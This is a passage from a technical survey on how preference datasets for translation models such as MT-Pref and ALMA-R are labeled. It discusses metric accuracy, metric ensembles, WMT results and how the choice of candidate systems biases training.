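which gives q ≈ 0.72. If people and metrics tend to make the same mistakes, for instance by overlooking an omission in a fluent sentence, the true figure is lower.

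MT-Pref's labels could be worse than Li and colleagues' because its metric, unlike COMET, had no human reference to compare with. But they could also be better, because MT-Pref pairs the best and worst translations from up to six systems, whereas Li and colleagues compared translations by a single model, which are often similar.

### Ranking systems is easier

Agrawal and colleagues also compared how COMET and the linguists ranked the five systems. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten system pairs in each translation direction, although COMET's Spearman correlation within a source for Chinese–English, 0.211, was the lowest in the table.

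Averaging explains why metrics rank systems more reliably than individual translations. Suppose one system's translations are always 2 points better than another's, and the metric's estimate of this gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single source, the metric scores the better translation higher only 55% of the time. Over 200 sources, the error in the average gap shrinks by a factor of √200, to about 1.1 points, and the metric ranks the better system first 97% of the time.

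A preference label rests on one comparison, so averaging doesn't reduce the error in an individual label. Training on thousands of labels can cancel out some of their random errors, but not errors that always point in the same direction, such as inflated scores for a system that its developers tuned on the metric used for labeling.

Ten system pairs is also a small sample, and the English–German systems did not differ significantly. Lavie and colleagues report that in WMT's 2025 results, which cover 14 language pairs with references and around 20 systems for each, COMET-22 ordered only 70% of system pairs as the annotators did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the organizers simply prompted for a score, agreed with them on 85%.

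### WMT's results in 2025 and 2026

WMT mainly evaluates how well metrics rank systems by soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how certain each ranking is. If the human ratings show a clear difference between two systems, a metric gets full credit only if its scores show the same difference just as clearly.

The 2025 measure for single segments, which are now often whole paragraphs, was a form of pairwise accuracy that includes ties. A metric must predict a tie when the annotator gave two translations the same score, and WMT sets the threshold below which a gap in metric scores counts as a tie. One control metric uses only the source, so it gives every translation of that source the same score and can predict only ties. Its accuracy of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the annotators tied. A metric that ordered every pair at random and never predicted a tie would score about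 0.40 rather than 0.50.

The 2026 measure for segments is the Pearson correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores, calculated over pairs of translations that an annotator saw on the same screen. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reproduces the main figures.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 (accuracy) | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 (correlation) |
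|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

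In 2025, general-purpose language models were the best at evaluating systems but mediocre or poor at evaluating single segments. Claude 4 did worse than random ordering, presumably because it gave many translations the same round score. By 2026, language models were the best at both, by a wide margin on segments. Unlike chrF and COMET-22, they don't need a reference translation.

It is hard to say how much of this change is due to better models, because nearly everything else changed too. WMT switched to contrastive ESA, adopted a new measure and changed some of the languages. Professionals translated the 2025 references from scratch, but WMT says its 2026 references came from editing machine translations or from automatic generation and selection. Among the old metrics, COMET-22 moved slightly ahead of chrF on segments, while CometKiwi-22 trailed chrF in both years.

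A correlation of 0.736 may also sound more impressive than it is. If both sets of gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero, a correlation r means that the metric and the annotator prefer the same translation in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

That gives about 76% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 71% for COMET-22 and 64% for CometKiwi-22. The real shares could be lower, because the Pearson correlation gives most weight to the largest gaps. The 2026 figures cover eight language pairs, including English–Northern Sámi, which has little training text. Some systems probably translate it very poorly, and that spread in quality would also raise the correlation.

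Kanojia and colleagues saw this effect among metrics. The scores of MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87 over all the candidate translations, mainly because all three distinguished usable translations from broken ones. When the researchers rescored 25,824 translations from WMT's 2025 test, MetricX-24 agreed with the annotators on only 58.3% of segment pairs, CometKiwi-XL on 56.6%, and xCOMET-XL, one of the two metrics in the ensemble that labeled MT-Pref, on 55.9%.

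They then looked only at the translation people rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs. Human scores for these translations correlated at 0.495 with MetricX-24, 0.166 with xCOMET-XL and 0.071 with CometKiwi-XL. These correlations are across paragraphs and languages rather than between translations of one source, and some of MetricX-24's advantage may come from giving low scores to Estonian and Icelandic, the two languages whose best translations people also rated lowest. The low correlations for xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL are still a reason to be cautious about using them on strong translations.

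Metrics can miss even gross failures. In 2025 some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet although WMT had asked for Cyrillic, and annotators scored many of these translations below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could pick out such translations, using the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of them and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%, although chrF was among the best metrics at ordering segments that year.

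Kanojia and colleagues' first selector, which combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, chose a translation in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. Most of these were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. This error is less likely in MT-Pref and ALMA-R, which cover mostly larger languages, but a dataset for smaller languages would need a separate language check.

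### Are people a better benchmark?

Tencent's team developed TransRubric, a judge that has a language model list a translation's errors and their severity before scoring it. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash, it reached 0.744 on WMT's 2026 segment measure, slightly above the 0.736 the same model reached as an ordinary entry.

The team also compared a version of TransRubric built on two open models with ten professional annotators. For each of 217 texts, the annotators scored three translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts revised these scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the gold standard. The annotators agreed with the gold standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and the best annotator agreed on 61.3%. TransRubric agreed on 59.9%, fourth among the eleven raters.

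If these numbers are right, a single professional is barely better than chance on close pairs, and a good automatic judge is already better than most professionals. But the comparison may be unfair to the annotators. An average of ten scores almost never produces a tie, so an annotator who gives two translations the same score can't match it. If the team counted these ties as errors, the human figures are too low. As the team points out, though, the gold standard is built from the annotators' own scores, which should help them.

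*Hy-MT3* also presents TransRubric as more consistent than people. Its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, against 15.6 points across the ten annotators. But the first figure measures variation between runs of a single judge, while the second measures disagreement among ten different people. Any systematic error in the judge will also recur across its runs, and a model trained on the resulting preference data can learn that error.

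### Accuracy counts for more than fluency

A good translation preserves the meaning of the source, which researchers call accuracy or adequacy, and reads well, which they call fluency. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately for accuracy errors and fluency errors. Judging accuracy requires both texts, but the fluency prompt includes only the translation, because the source could lead the model to judge meaning instead.

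The standard tests of metrics give accuracy more weight than fluency, partly because the rating instructions do. The guidelines for MT-Pref's linguists define each level of the scale first by how much of the meaning survives, and at the lowest level "Grammar is irrelevant". Kim and colleagues took their severity scale from WMT's criteria for human annotators, which count an error as major if it noticeably distorts the meaning. Under these criteria, a clumsy but clear sentence contains only minor errors. A hurried annotator can still overlook a mistranslation in fluent prose, which is one reason critics say DA ratings favor fluency in practice.

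The choice of systems matters too. Suppose the human score is the sum of accuracy and fluency, which vary independently with standard deviations a and f. A metric that measures accuracy perfectly and ignores fluency then has a Pearson correlation of

a / √(a² + f²)

with the human score. If accuracy varies twice as much as fluency, this metric reaches 0.89, while a perfect measure of fluency reaches only 0.45. If fluency varies twice as much, the two figures swap.

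WMT's tests include both small open models and the best commercial ones. Their translations range from excellent to unusable, so they probably vary widely in accuracy. Preference data often compares strong systems that all convey the meaning, and the better translation may just be the one that reads better. A metric that does well in WMT's tests could therefore be a poor choice for such pairs, even if WMT's annotators made no mistakes.

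Another control metric in the 2025 test uses only the translation, so it can't check accuracy. It scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above CometKiwi-22 and GPT-4.1, which also used the source. This doesn't prove that fluency decides the human scores, because weak systems tend to produce translations that are both clumsy and inaccurate, and a metric can identify these by their clumsiness alone. It can't do this when comparing two fluent translations.

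Automatic judges may also penalize translators for departing from the wording of the source. For Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, WMT's 2026 data contained two human translations, one made by editing machine output and one written from scratch. In both language pairs, FACET ranked the edited version first and the one from scratch fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that either the edited translations are more polished or the judge is more tolerant of text that follows the structure of the source, but they had no human ratings to test which explanation is right. If the second is right, preference labels from such a judge would teach a model to translate more literally, whether or not readers prefer it.

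## Combining several metrics into one label

The labels in both main datasets come from averaging two metrics that score translations without a reference. For ALMA-R, Xu and colleagues averaged CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL. For MT-Pref, Agrawal and colleagues averaged two sizes of xCOMET, XL and XXL. In both datasets, the translation with the highest average is labeled as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. How much averaging helps depends mostly on how often the two metrics make the same mistake.

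### A plain average can give one metric most of the weight

Suppose two metrics, M1 and M2, score four translations from 0 to 100:

| Translation | M1 | M2 | Plain average | Average after rescaling | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 86 | 85.0 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| B | 81 | 94 | 87.5 | 0.54 | 2 |
| C | 82 | 72 | 77.0 | −0.54 | 3 |
| D | 79 | 80 | 79.5 | −0.88 | 3.5 |

The plain average makes B the chosen translation and C the rejected one, the same pair M2 would produce alone. M1 ranks C above B, but its scores span only 5 points while M2's span 22, so M1 has no effect on the label.

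One remedy is to rescale each metric's scores in the same way as scores from strict and lenient raters. Another is rank averaging, which replaces each score with the translation's rank under that metric. Here, under both methods, A is the chosen translation and D the rejected one, so the triplet shares only the source with the first one.

The two metrics behind ALMA-R's labels can rank translations differently. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives both metrics' scores for Chinese translations of a sentence about the evacuation of nearly 100 residents. One translation breaks off in the middle of the verb and ends with the English word "evacuated". It gets 80.1 from CometKiwi-XXL and 99.0 from xCOMET-XXL, while a correct translation gets 73.9 and 99.2. xCOMET-XXL scores the correct translation only 0.2 points higher, and CometKiwi-XXL scores it 6.2 points lower. ALMA-R's method would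 therefore give the faulty translation 89.5 and the correct one 86.5.

Rescaling would not have fixed this label. Wang and colleagues also list a third translation, which scores highest on both metrics. If we rescale over all three, the half-English sentence still scores slightly higher than the correct one (−0.64 against −0.73), and if we average ranks, the two tie. Rescaling within a single source also gives the three xCOMET-XXL scores, which all lie between 99 and 100, as much weight as the CometKiwi-XXL scores, which span 22 points. It may be safer to divide each metric's scores by its average within-source spread across the whole dataset, so that large gaps stay large. Rank averaging ignores the size of the gaps, so a disastrous translation counts the same as one that is slightly worse than the rest.

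### What averaging can gain

Let z₁ and z₂ be two metrics' scores and h the human scores, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose each metric has a correlation r with the human scores, and the metrics have a correlation c with each other. The covariance of the average, (z₁ + z₂)/2, with h is then (r + r)/2 = r, and the variance of the average is

(1 + 1 + 2c)/4 = (1 + c)/2.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations, and h has a standard deviation of 1, so the average correlates with the human scores at

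r / √((1 + c)/2) = r · √(2/(1 + c)).

Averaging two metrics raises the correlation by 41% if they are unrelated (c = 0), by 5% if c = 0.8, and not at all if c = 1. Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't help much. With n metrics, the correlation rises by a factor of √(n/(1 + (n − 1)c)), which never exceeds 1.12 when c = 0.8.

If the two metrics have different correlations r₁ and r₂ with the human scores, the formula uses their mean in place of r. In MT-Pref's English–German ratings, xCOMET-XL had a Spearman correlation of 0.300 with the linguist and xCOMET-XXL had 0.312. The ensemble reached 0.329, which is 7.5% above their mean of 0.306 and implies a correlation c of about 0.73 between the two metrics. In Chinese–English, both metrics had 0.410 and the ensemble had 0.411, which implies a c of 0.99. These estimates are rough, since the two models are unlikely to be near-copies of each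 other in only one language pair. The formula is exact only for Pearson correlations of rescaled scores, while these are Spearman correlations of a plain average, from about 200 sources per language pair. In both pairs, the ensemble's correlation with the linguist was only slightly higher than that of the better single metric.

A second metric can also do harm. An equally weighted average beats the better metric alone only if

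r₂/r₁ > √(2(1 + c)) − 1.

If two metrics have a correlation of c = 0.8 with each other, averaging them beats using the stronger one alone only if the weaker one's correlation with human ratings is at least 90% of the stronger one's. At c = 0.5, the threshold is 73%. ALMA-R's combination of metrics fails this test on MT-Pref's English–German ratings. CometKiwi-XXL's correlation with those ratings was 0.238, only 76% of xCOMET-XXL's, so including it would have helped only if c were below about 0.55. The average of the two had a correlation of 0.271, lower than xCOMET-XXL alone. This is also slightly below the midpoint of the two metrics' correlations, perhaps because CometKiwi-XXL's scores vary more and so carried more than half the weight.

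### Errors that averaging keeps

If the two xCOMET models made unrelated errors, they would correlate with each other only because both agree with the linguist, and their correlation in English–German would be about 0.300 × 0.312, or 0.09. The estimate above was 0.73. Part of the difference may come from the linguist, since both models can detect real flaws that one hurried person misses. But even if each model had a correlation of 0.6 with the true quality, unrelated errors would give a correlation of only 0.36 between the models. The rest must come from errors that the models share, which averaging does not remove.

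These metrics are likely to share errors because developers build them from some of the same models and training data. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) describes the models and data behind several of them. xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL both start from the language model XLM-R XL and were trained on DA ratings. Google's MetricX-23 starts from a different language model, mT5, but its training data also includes DA ratings, from 2015 to 2020. All three metrics may therefore share the bias toward fluency that critics see in DA ratings.

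Wang and colleagues tested the two metrics behind ALMA-R's labels on HalOmi, a benchmark in which people marked omissions and invented content in machine translations. On translations that were either complete or left out everything, the correlation between metric scores and human omission labels was 0.66 for CometKiwi-XXL and 0.73 for xCOMET-XXL. Including partial omissions lowered these correlations to 0.54 and 0.62. On average, both metrics still scored partial omissions far below complete translations (36 versus 64 for CometKiwi-XXL, 53 versus 80 for xCOMET-XXL), and the correlation for a language model prompted to look for missing content also fell, from 0.80 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues' description of this as a blind spot is therefore too strong, but both metrics do become less reliable on the same kind of error, which is common in strong systems' output.

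### Changing the labels and retraining

The direct test of an ensemble is to train one model on its labels and another on a single metric's labels. Xu and colleagues did this for ALMA-R, with the following average scores:

| Source of the labels | Into English, CometKiwi-XXL | Into English, xCOMET-XXL | Out of English, CometKiwi-XXL | Out of English, xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
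| CometKiwi-XXL | 82.59 | 88.82 | 85.87 | 93.97 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.33 | 89.17 | 85.43 | 94.09 |
| Average of both | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

In every column, the labels from the metric doing the scoring rank first, and the ensemble's labels rank second. The differences are at most 0.44 points. Estimates reproduced by Xu and colleagues suggest that when two systems differ by that much, people agree with the metric about which is better only about 60% of the time. On the smaller CometKiwi-22, which wasn't used for labeling, the ensemble and CometKiwi-XXL alone score within 0.03 points of each other. With only three candidates per source, the two metrics presumably pick the same pair most of the time. Adding the second metric doubled the amount of scoring and brought no measurable benefit, although no one compared these versions by human evaluation.

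Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar test on MT-Pref. They relabeled the dataset with the average of xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL, the combination used for ALMA-R, and trained TowerInstruct-7B on each version. For translation out of English, the COMET score was 85.05 with the original labels and 84.86 with the new ones, compared with 84.32 before training. Into English, the scores were 83.14 with the original labels and 83.15 with the new ones.

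Agrawal and colleagues take this as support for choosing the labeling metric by its agreement with experts. The result points that way, since the xCOMET pair had agreed better with the linguists. A model trained on 6,000 of the 18,000 original triplets scored 84.81 when translating out of English, so the worse labels lowered the score about as much as discarding two thirds of the data. But by the earlier estimates, people would agree with a COMET difference of 0.19 only about 60% of the time, and there was no difference when translating into English.

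### Multiplying by a faithfulness score

Averaging metrics lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, so a fluent translation may win despite a serious omission. M²PO, a method from Alibaba, instead multiplies the CometKiwi-XXL score by a coefficient. To set the coefficient, GPT-4o-mini compares each translation with its source and puts it in one of four categories: full match (1.0), high partial match (0.7), low partial match (0.3) or no match (0.1).

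For the half-English sentence about the evacuation, this gives 80.1 × 0.3 = 24.0, while the correct translation keeps its 73.9. The penalty is not always large enough. Wang and colleagues also discuss a German notice asking people to recycle only completely emptied containers. One translation leaves out both "only" and "completely" and scores 69.4 on CometKiwi-XXL, while another leaves out just "completely" and scores 45.5. With coefficients of 0.7 and 1.0, the products are 48.6 and 45.5, so the less faithful translation still scores higher, although Wang and colleagues present this as a case where the coefficient corrects the metric's ranking.

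M²PO adds a third signal, the average log probability that the model being trained assigns to each word piece of the translation. Wang and colleagues rescale this signal and the combined quality score across the eight candidates for each source, then take a weighted average of the two. The weight of the model's own probability rises from 10% to 90% during training, so the labels can change. The method also forms four pairs per source instead of one, matching the best candidate with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.

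The table shows results on WMT's 2023 test set for GemmaX2-28-9B, an open translation model. Coverage is the percentage of the source's content that the translation preserves, as rated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | Coverage | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| CometKiwi-XXL labels, one pair per source | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| All three signals, one pair per source | 97.42 | 89.16 |
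| M²PO without the faithfulness coefficient | 96.99 | 89.28 |
| Full M²PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the closest estimate of the effect of better labels, at 0.29 points of coverage and 0.57 of xCOMET. Within the full method, the faithfulness coefficient adds 0.88 points of coverage and 0.39 of xCOMET. The coverage gain is less surprising, because the coefficient and the coverage score both come from asking a language model whether the translation omits or invents anything. When Wang and colleagues replaced CometKiwi-XXL with the newer MetricX-24-XXL, the coefficient added only 0.37 points of coverage, apparently because the better metric left less to correct.

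Human annotators also compared translations of 450 texts. They judged 89.1% of M²PO's translations fully faithful, compared with 72.7% for the untrained model and 87.1% for GPT-4o-mini, which produced half of the training candidates. The difference between M²PO and GPT-4o-mini was nine translations. The annotators did not rate a version trained without the coefficient, so their results support the method as a whole but can't show what the faithfulness score contributed. Classifying all 160,000 candidates for the score cost about $9.

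### Accurate metrics or different ones?

For small candidate pools like those of ALMA-R and MT-Pref, the accuracy of the members matters more than their diversity. Today's neural metrics are so similar that a clearly weaker one usually costs more than its independence is worth. The calculation above assumed equal weights, however, and a developer with enough human ratings can fit the weights instead. For two rescaled metrics, the best weight for the second is proportional to

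r₂ − c · r₁.

A second metric should get a positive weight only if its correlation with human ratings is more than c times that of the first, where c is the correlation between the two metrics. A near-copy of a better metric does not meet this condition, even if it is quite accurate.

Anugraha and colleagues fitted weights in this way, using a search that repeatedly tries weights predicted to improve the result. They converted nine reference-based metrics to a common scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the weights that gave the highest Kendall's τ with WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2022. The largest MetricX-23 model received a weight of 1.00, xCOMET-XL 0.27, COMET-22 0.21, and the other six metrics zero. Those six included the two smaller MetricX-23 models, although both agreed well with the human ratings. Their zero weights are expected because they are near-copies of the largest model. The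 weights probably overstate MetricX's influence, because its scale runs from 0 to 25 error points and the scores of good translations rarely cover more than a small part of it.

On WMT's 2024 test, this ensemble scored an average of 0.725, just ahead of the best single metric, MetricX-24, at 0.721. The version without references, which preference data usually needs, scored 0.68, below the 0.71 of MetricX-24 without references. Anugraha and colleagues had left out the largest models to save memory, and carefully weighting older metrics did not make up for the lack of a better one.

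The best evidence for using diverse metrics comes from Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used metrics to pick the best of 128 translations sampled from Gemini 1.0 Pro, much as one would pick the chosen translation for a preference dataset. Some metrics scored each sample against the source, and others compared it with all the other samples as if those were references. Annotators then used MQM to rate the selected translations of 400 sources in each of six language pairs.

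Selection by a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next word piece, and in a few cases it was significantly worse. It often improved fluency but made translations less accurate. Rank averaging over a varied set of metrics gave significantly better translations than greedy decoding. The most successful set combined MetricX with COMET-22, BLEURT (another neural metric), BLEU and chrF, although the last two are weak metrics on their own. A larger set that added the xCOMET and CometKiwi models did worse in both language pairs where annotators rated it.

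Combining different metrics can help avoid errors that some of them miss. In one Chinese text, a seller says an order hasn't shipped yet. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 gave that translation lower scores, and the ensembles didn't select it.

The same ratings also provide a second test of MT-Pref's pair of metrics, with references. The average of xCOMET-XL and xCOMET-XXL agreed with the annotators better than the stronger of the two did in only three of the six language pairs. When Kovacs and colleagues added COMET-22, agreement rose in five of the six, although COMET-22 alone was less accurate than xCOMET-XL in all of them. In Chinese–English, for example, Kendall's τ was 0.335 for xCOMET-XL, 0.326 for the pair and 0.346 for all three. Adding a different metric can therefore help even if it is somewhat weaker,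 but none of these gains exceeded 0.02.

The size of the pool probably explains why diversity mattered so much more in the selection experiment. Among 128 samples, there is a good chance that at least one contains a mistake but still scores highly on a particular metric, and selecting by that metric will pick it. ALMA-R has three candidates per source and MT-Pref at most six, so such a translation is less likely to appear. A developer who samples dozens of translations per source would have more reason to use a varied set of metrics.

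## Choosing the candidate translations and picking the pair

For both ALMA-R's data and MT-Pref, several systems translate each source text, and metric scores decide which two translations form the triplet. If the candidate pool for source x is y₁, …, yₙ with scores s₁, …, sₙ, the triplet is

(x, yⱼ, yₖ), where sⱼ is the highest score and sₖ the lowest.

The procedure discards all the candidates in between. It is simple, but the mix of translations in the pool affects how often the labels are right and what a model can learn from them.

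### Two candidate pools

| | ALMA-R's data | MT-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | FLORES-200 sentences | Web texts from after July 2022 |
| Languages paired with English | Chinese, Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian | Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish |
| Translation directions | 10 | 18 |
| Sources per direction | About 2,000 | About 1,000 |
| Candidates | Reference translation, GPT-4, ALMA-13B-LoRA | NLLB-54B, ALMA-13B, GPT-4, Google Translate, TowerInstruct-13B, TowerInstruct-7B |

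Only five of MT-Pref's 18 translation directions have all six candidates. Of MT-Pref's languages, ALMA-13B supports only English, German, Chinese and Russian. Agrawal and colleagues also left out NLLB, Meta's conventional translation model for about 200 languages, for Chinese–English and Korean–English, where it often invented content. Most directions therefore have five candidates, and Korean–English has four.

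The MT-Pref texts come from two large web collections. Agrawal and colleagues filtered them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, to remove junk such as long strings of numbers. The texts are recent, so translation systems are less likely to have been trained on them. ALMA-R's pool uses texts from FLORES-200, and ALMA's developers had already trained ALMA on part of that dataset.

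### How many labels are wrong?

Agrawal and colleagues report no expert check of the finished triplets, but their correlations allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the true quality of the candidates and their metric scores both follow a bell curve, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and that the two have a correlation of r. If two candidates' scores differ by g, their true quality differs by r · g on average, with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). The higher-scoring candidate is then really the better one with probability

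Φ(r · g / √(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In English–German, the correlation between MT-Pref's metric and the linguist was about 0.33. With that correlation, the label is right about 73% of the time when the two scores are 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is the average gap between the highest and lowest of six scores. It is right only 55% of the time when the scores are half a standard deviation apart.

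| Candidates per source | Correct labels at r = 0.33 (our calculation) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 24 | 83% |
| 50 | 86% |

These figures understate the metric's accuracy because they treat the linguist's ratings as error-free. If two linguists' scores for the same translations had a correlation of 0.55, similar to the figures for the English–Hebrew ratings described earlier, the metric's correlation with true quality would be about 0.33/√0.55, or 0.44. About 80% of the labels from six candidates would then be right.

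The model also assumes that all the systems are equally good on average. But NLLB, which the linguists did not rate, is clearly weaker than the others, and metrics usually score a much weaker translation below a good one. MT-Pref's labels may therefore be more accurate than estimated, but only because NLLB's translation is the rejected one in so many pairs.

### When the label depends on the system

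NLLB supplies about 46% of the rejected translations in MT-Pref. It was used for only 16 of the 18 language directions, so its share of the rejected translations in those 16 must be just over half. If the five systems were equally good, each would supply a fifth. The chosen translations are spread more evenly over GPT-4, Google Translate and the two TowerInstruct models.

A model can do well on such data by avoiding whatever is typical of NLLB, whether or not it is a mistake. If the model would never have translated like NLLB anyway, it may learn little from these pairs.

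GPT-4 produced 45% of the chosen translations in ALMA-R's data, more than any other source, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Xu and colleagues give shares by language, apparently also for the chosen translations. GPT-4's share ranges from 35% for Chinese to 44% for Russian, ALMA's from 31% to 46%, and the reference's from 17% to 27%. On average, the chosen translations are significantly longer than the rejected ones, so a model trained on the data could learn that longer is better.

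The judge can also introduce bias. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe training a newer family of translation models that also answer general requests. For those requests, they tried several reward models, which score a chatbot's answers much as a metric scores translations. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 tended to overrate Gemma 2's own answers. The researchers switched to one built on Llama 3, which did not show the same bias toward Llama's answers.

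### MT-Pref and ALMA-R's data compared

Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B on each dataset with CPO and tested it on WMT's 2023 texts. For MetricX, lower is better.

| Training data | Out of English, chrF | Out of English, COMET | Out of English, MetricX | Into English, chrF | Into English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 1.78 | 58.87 | 82.77 |
| MT-Pref, 18,000 triplets | 52.95 | 85.05 | 1.59 | 59.62 | 83.14 |
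| MT-Pref with ALMA-R's metrics, 18,000 | 52.87 | 84.86 | 1.66 | 59.86 | 83.15 |
| ALMA-R, 14,000 | 49.87 | 84.89 | 1.42 | 59.63 | 83.24 |
| MT-Pref, 6,000 | 52.98 | 84.81 | 1.66 | 59.63 | 83.09 |
| ALMA-R, 6,000 | 51.02 | 84.76 | 1.52 | 59.72 | 83.15 |

For translation out of English, training on ALMA-R's data lowered chrF by 2.4 points, while training on MT-Pref raised it by 0.7. The loss was smaller with 6,000 triplets than with 14,000, so it seems to grow with training. It must come from the candidate translations or the source texts rather than the labeling metrics, because MT-Pref shows no such loss when labeled with the same two metrics as ALMA-R.

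Agrawal and colleagues found that the model trained on ALMA-R's data wrote much longer translations. Extra words lower chrF if they don't match anything in the reference. They suggest that when one system's translations are chosen as the preferred ones too often, the trained model picks up that system's habits, in this case GPT-4's wordiness. They add that it is unclear whether people like the longer translations.

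But the table doesn't show that ALMA-R's data produces worse translations. The two datasets do equally well for translation into English. For translation out of English, their COMET scores are close, and ALMA-R's data has better MetricX scores at both sizes. Only a human evaluation could show whether the longer translations are padded or more complete, and Agrawal and colleagues did not run one on the trained models.

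### Removing one system at a time

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, tested the effect of each candidate directly. They rebuilt ALMA-R's data with xCOMET-XXL as the only labeling metric, left out one of the three candidates at a time, and trained ALMA-13B-LoRA with CPO on each version. These are the results on WMT's 2022 test set:

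| Candidate pool | Into English, xCOMET | Into English, chrF | Out of English, xCOMET | Out of English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 87.80 | 58.53 | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| All three | 89.95 | 59.83 | 92.75 | 47.69 |
| Without ALMA | 89.59 | 59.94 | 92.74 | 48.54 |
| Without the reference | 89.91 | 60.59 | 92.44 | 50.67 |
| Without GPT-4 | 88.81 | 57.91 | 92.22 | 46.82 |

Removing GPT-4's translations lowers xCOMET the most, as expected, since they had the highest average score of the three. Xu and colleagues also found GPT-4's translations important for translating into English. They found ALMA's own translations important for translating out of English, but here removing them barely changes xCOMET.

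The chrF loss in Agrawal and colleagues' test seems to come mainly from the reference translations rather than from GPT-4. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results for translation out of English, chrF falls even further without GPT-4's translations, but ends up above the untrained model's score without the references. GPT-4's own translations also had a chrF of 56.94 in Agrawal and colleagues' test, so a model that copied GPT-4 well should have gained. GPT-4 may still explain the wordiness, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not measure length and trained a different model.

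Human translations in the training data make a model's output less like human translations only when training also pushes the model away from rejected translations. When the researchers used SFT to train ALMA on the chosen translations alone, chrF for translation out of English rose to about 50 whether or not the pool included references.

### Always choosing the same system

In another experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always took the chosen translation from the same source. For example, they always chose the reference and rejected a translation from GPT-4 or ALMA. They dropped a source sentence if neither system's translation had a lower xCOMET score than the reference, so the chosen translation always scored higher than the rejected one. The table gives the xCOMET scores after SFT on the chosen translations and after CPO on the pairs.

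| Chosen translation | Into English, SFT | Into English, CPO | Out of English, SFT | Out of English, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of the three | 89.13 | 89.95 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| Always ALMA's | 88.17 | 87.94 | 91.94 | 91.75 |
| Always the reference | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 |
| Always GPT-4's | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 |

CPO beats SFT only if the chosen translation can come from any of the systems. When the reference is always the chosen translation, CPO makes the model much worse than before training, and chrF for translation out of English falls from 49.49 to 39.81. SFT on the same references does not lower xCOMET.

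A likely explanation is that style predicts the label. Every chosen translation is human and every rejected one is from a machine, so the model can satisfy the objective by moving away from machine-like wording in general, including the wording of its own good translations. Metric scores cannot reveal this problem, because each pair looks fine on its own.

The same thing happened when the researchers used chrF as the labeling metric. The reference matches itself perfectly, so it always scores highest. CPO training on these labels lowered the xCOMET score for translation into English from 87.80 to 78.51, and removing the references raised it to 89.26.

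### Candidates from the model itself

If differences in style between systems cause the trouble, one remedy is to take all the candidates from one system. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each source from ALMA itself, ranked them by xCOMET, and found where ALMA's ordinary greedy-decoded output would fall in the ranking. They used the translation a fixed number of places above that output as the chosen one and the translation a fixed number of places below it as the rejected one. Adjusting these two numbers changes the quality of each translation in the pair, which is impossible with three fixed candidates.

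For a fair comparison, the researchers first matched the average scores of the three-system data, about 97 for the chosen translations and 88 for the rejected ones. They then built nine datasets by pairing each of three levels of chosen translations (averaging 93.6, 95.8 and 98.2) with each of three levels of rejected ones (75.4, 84.5 and 92.2). ALMA's ordinary output averaged 93.1.

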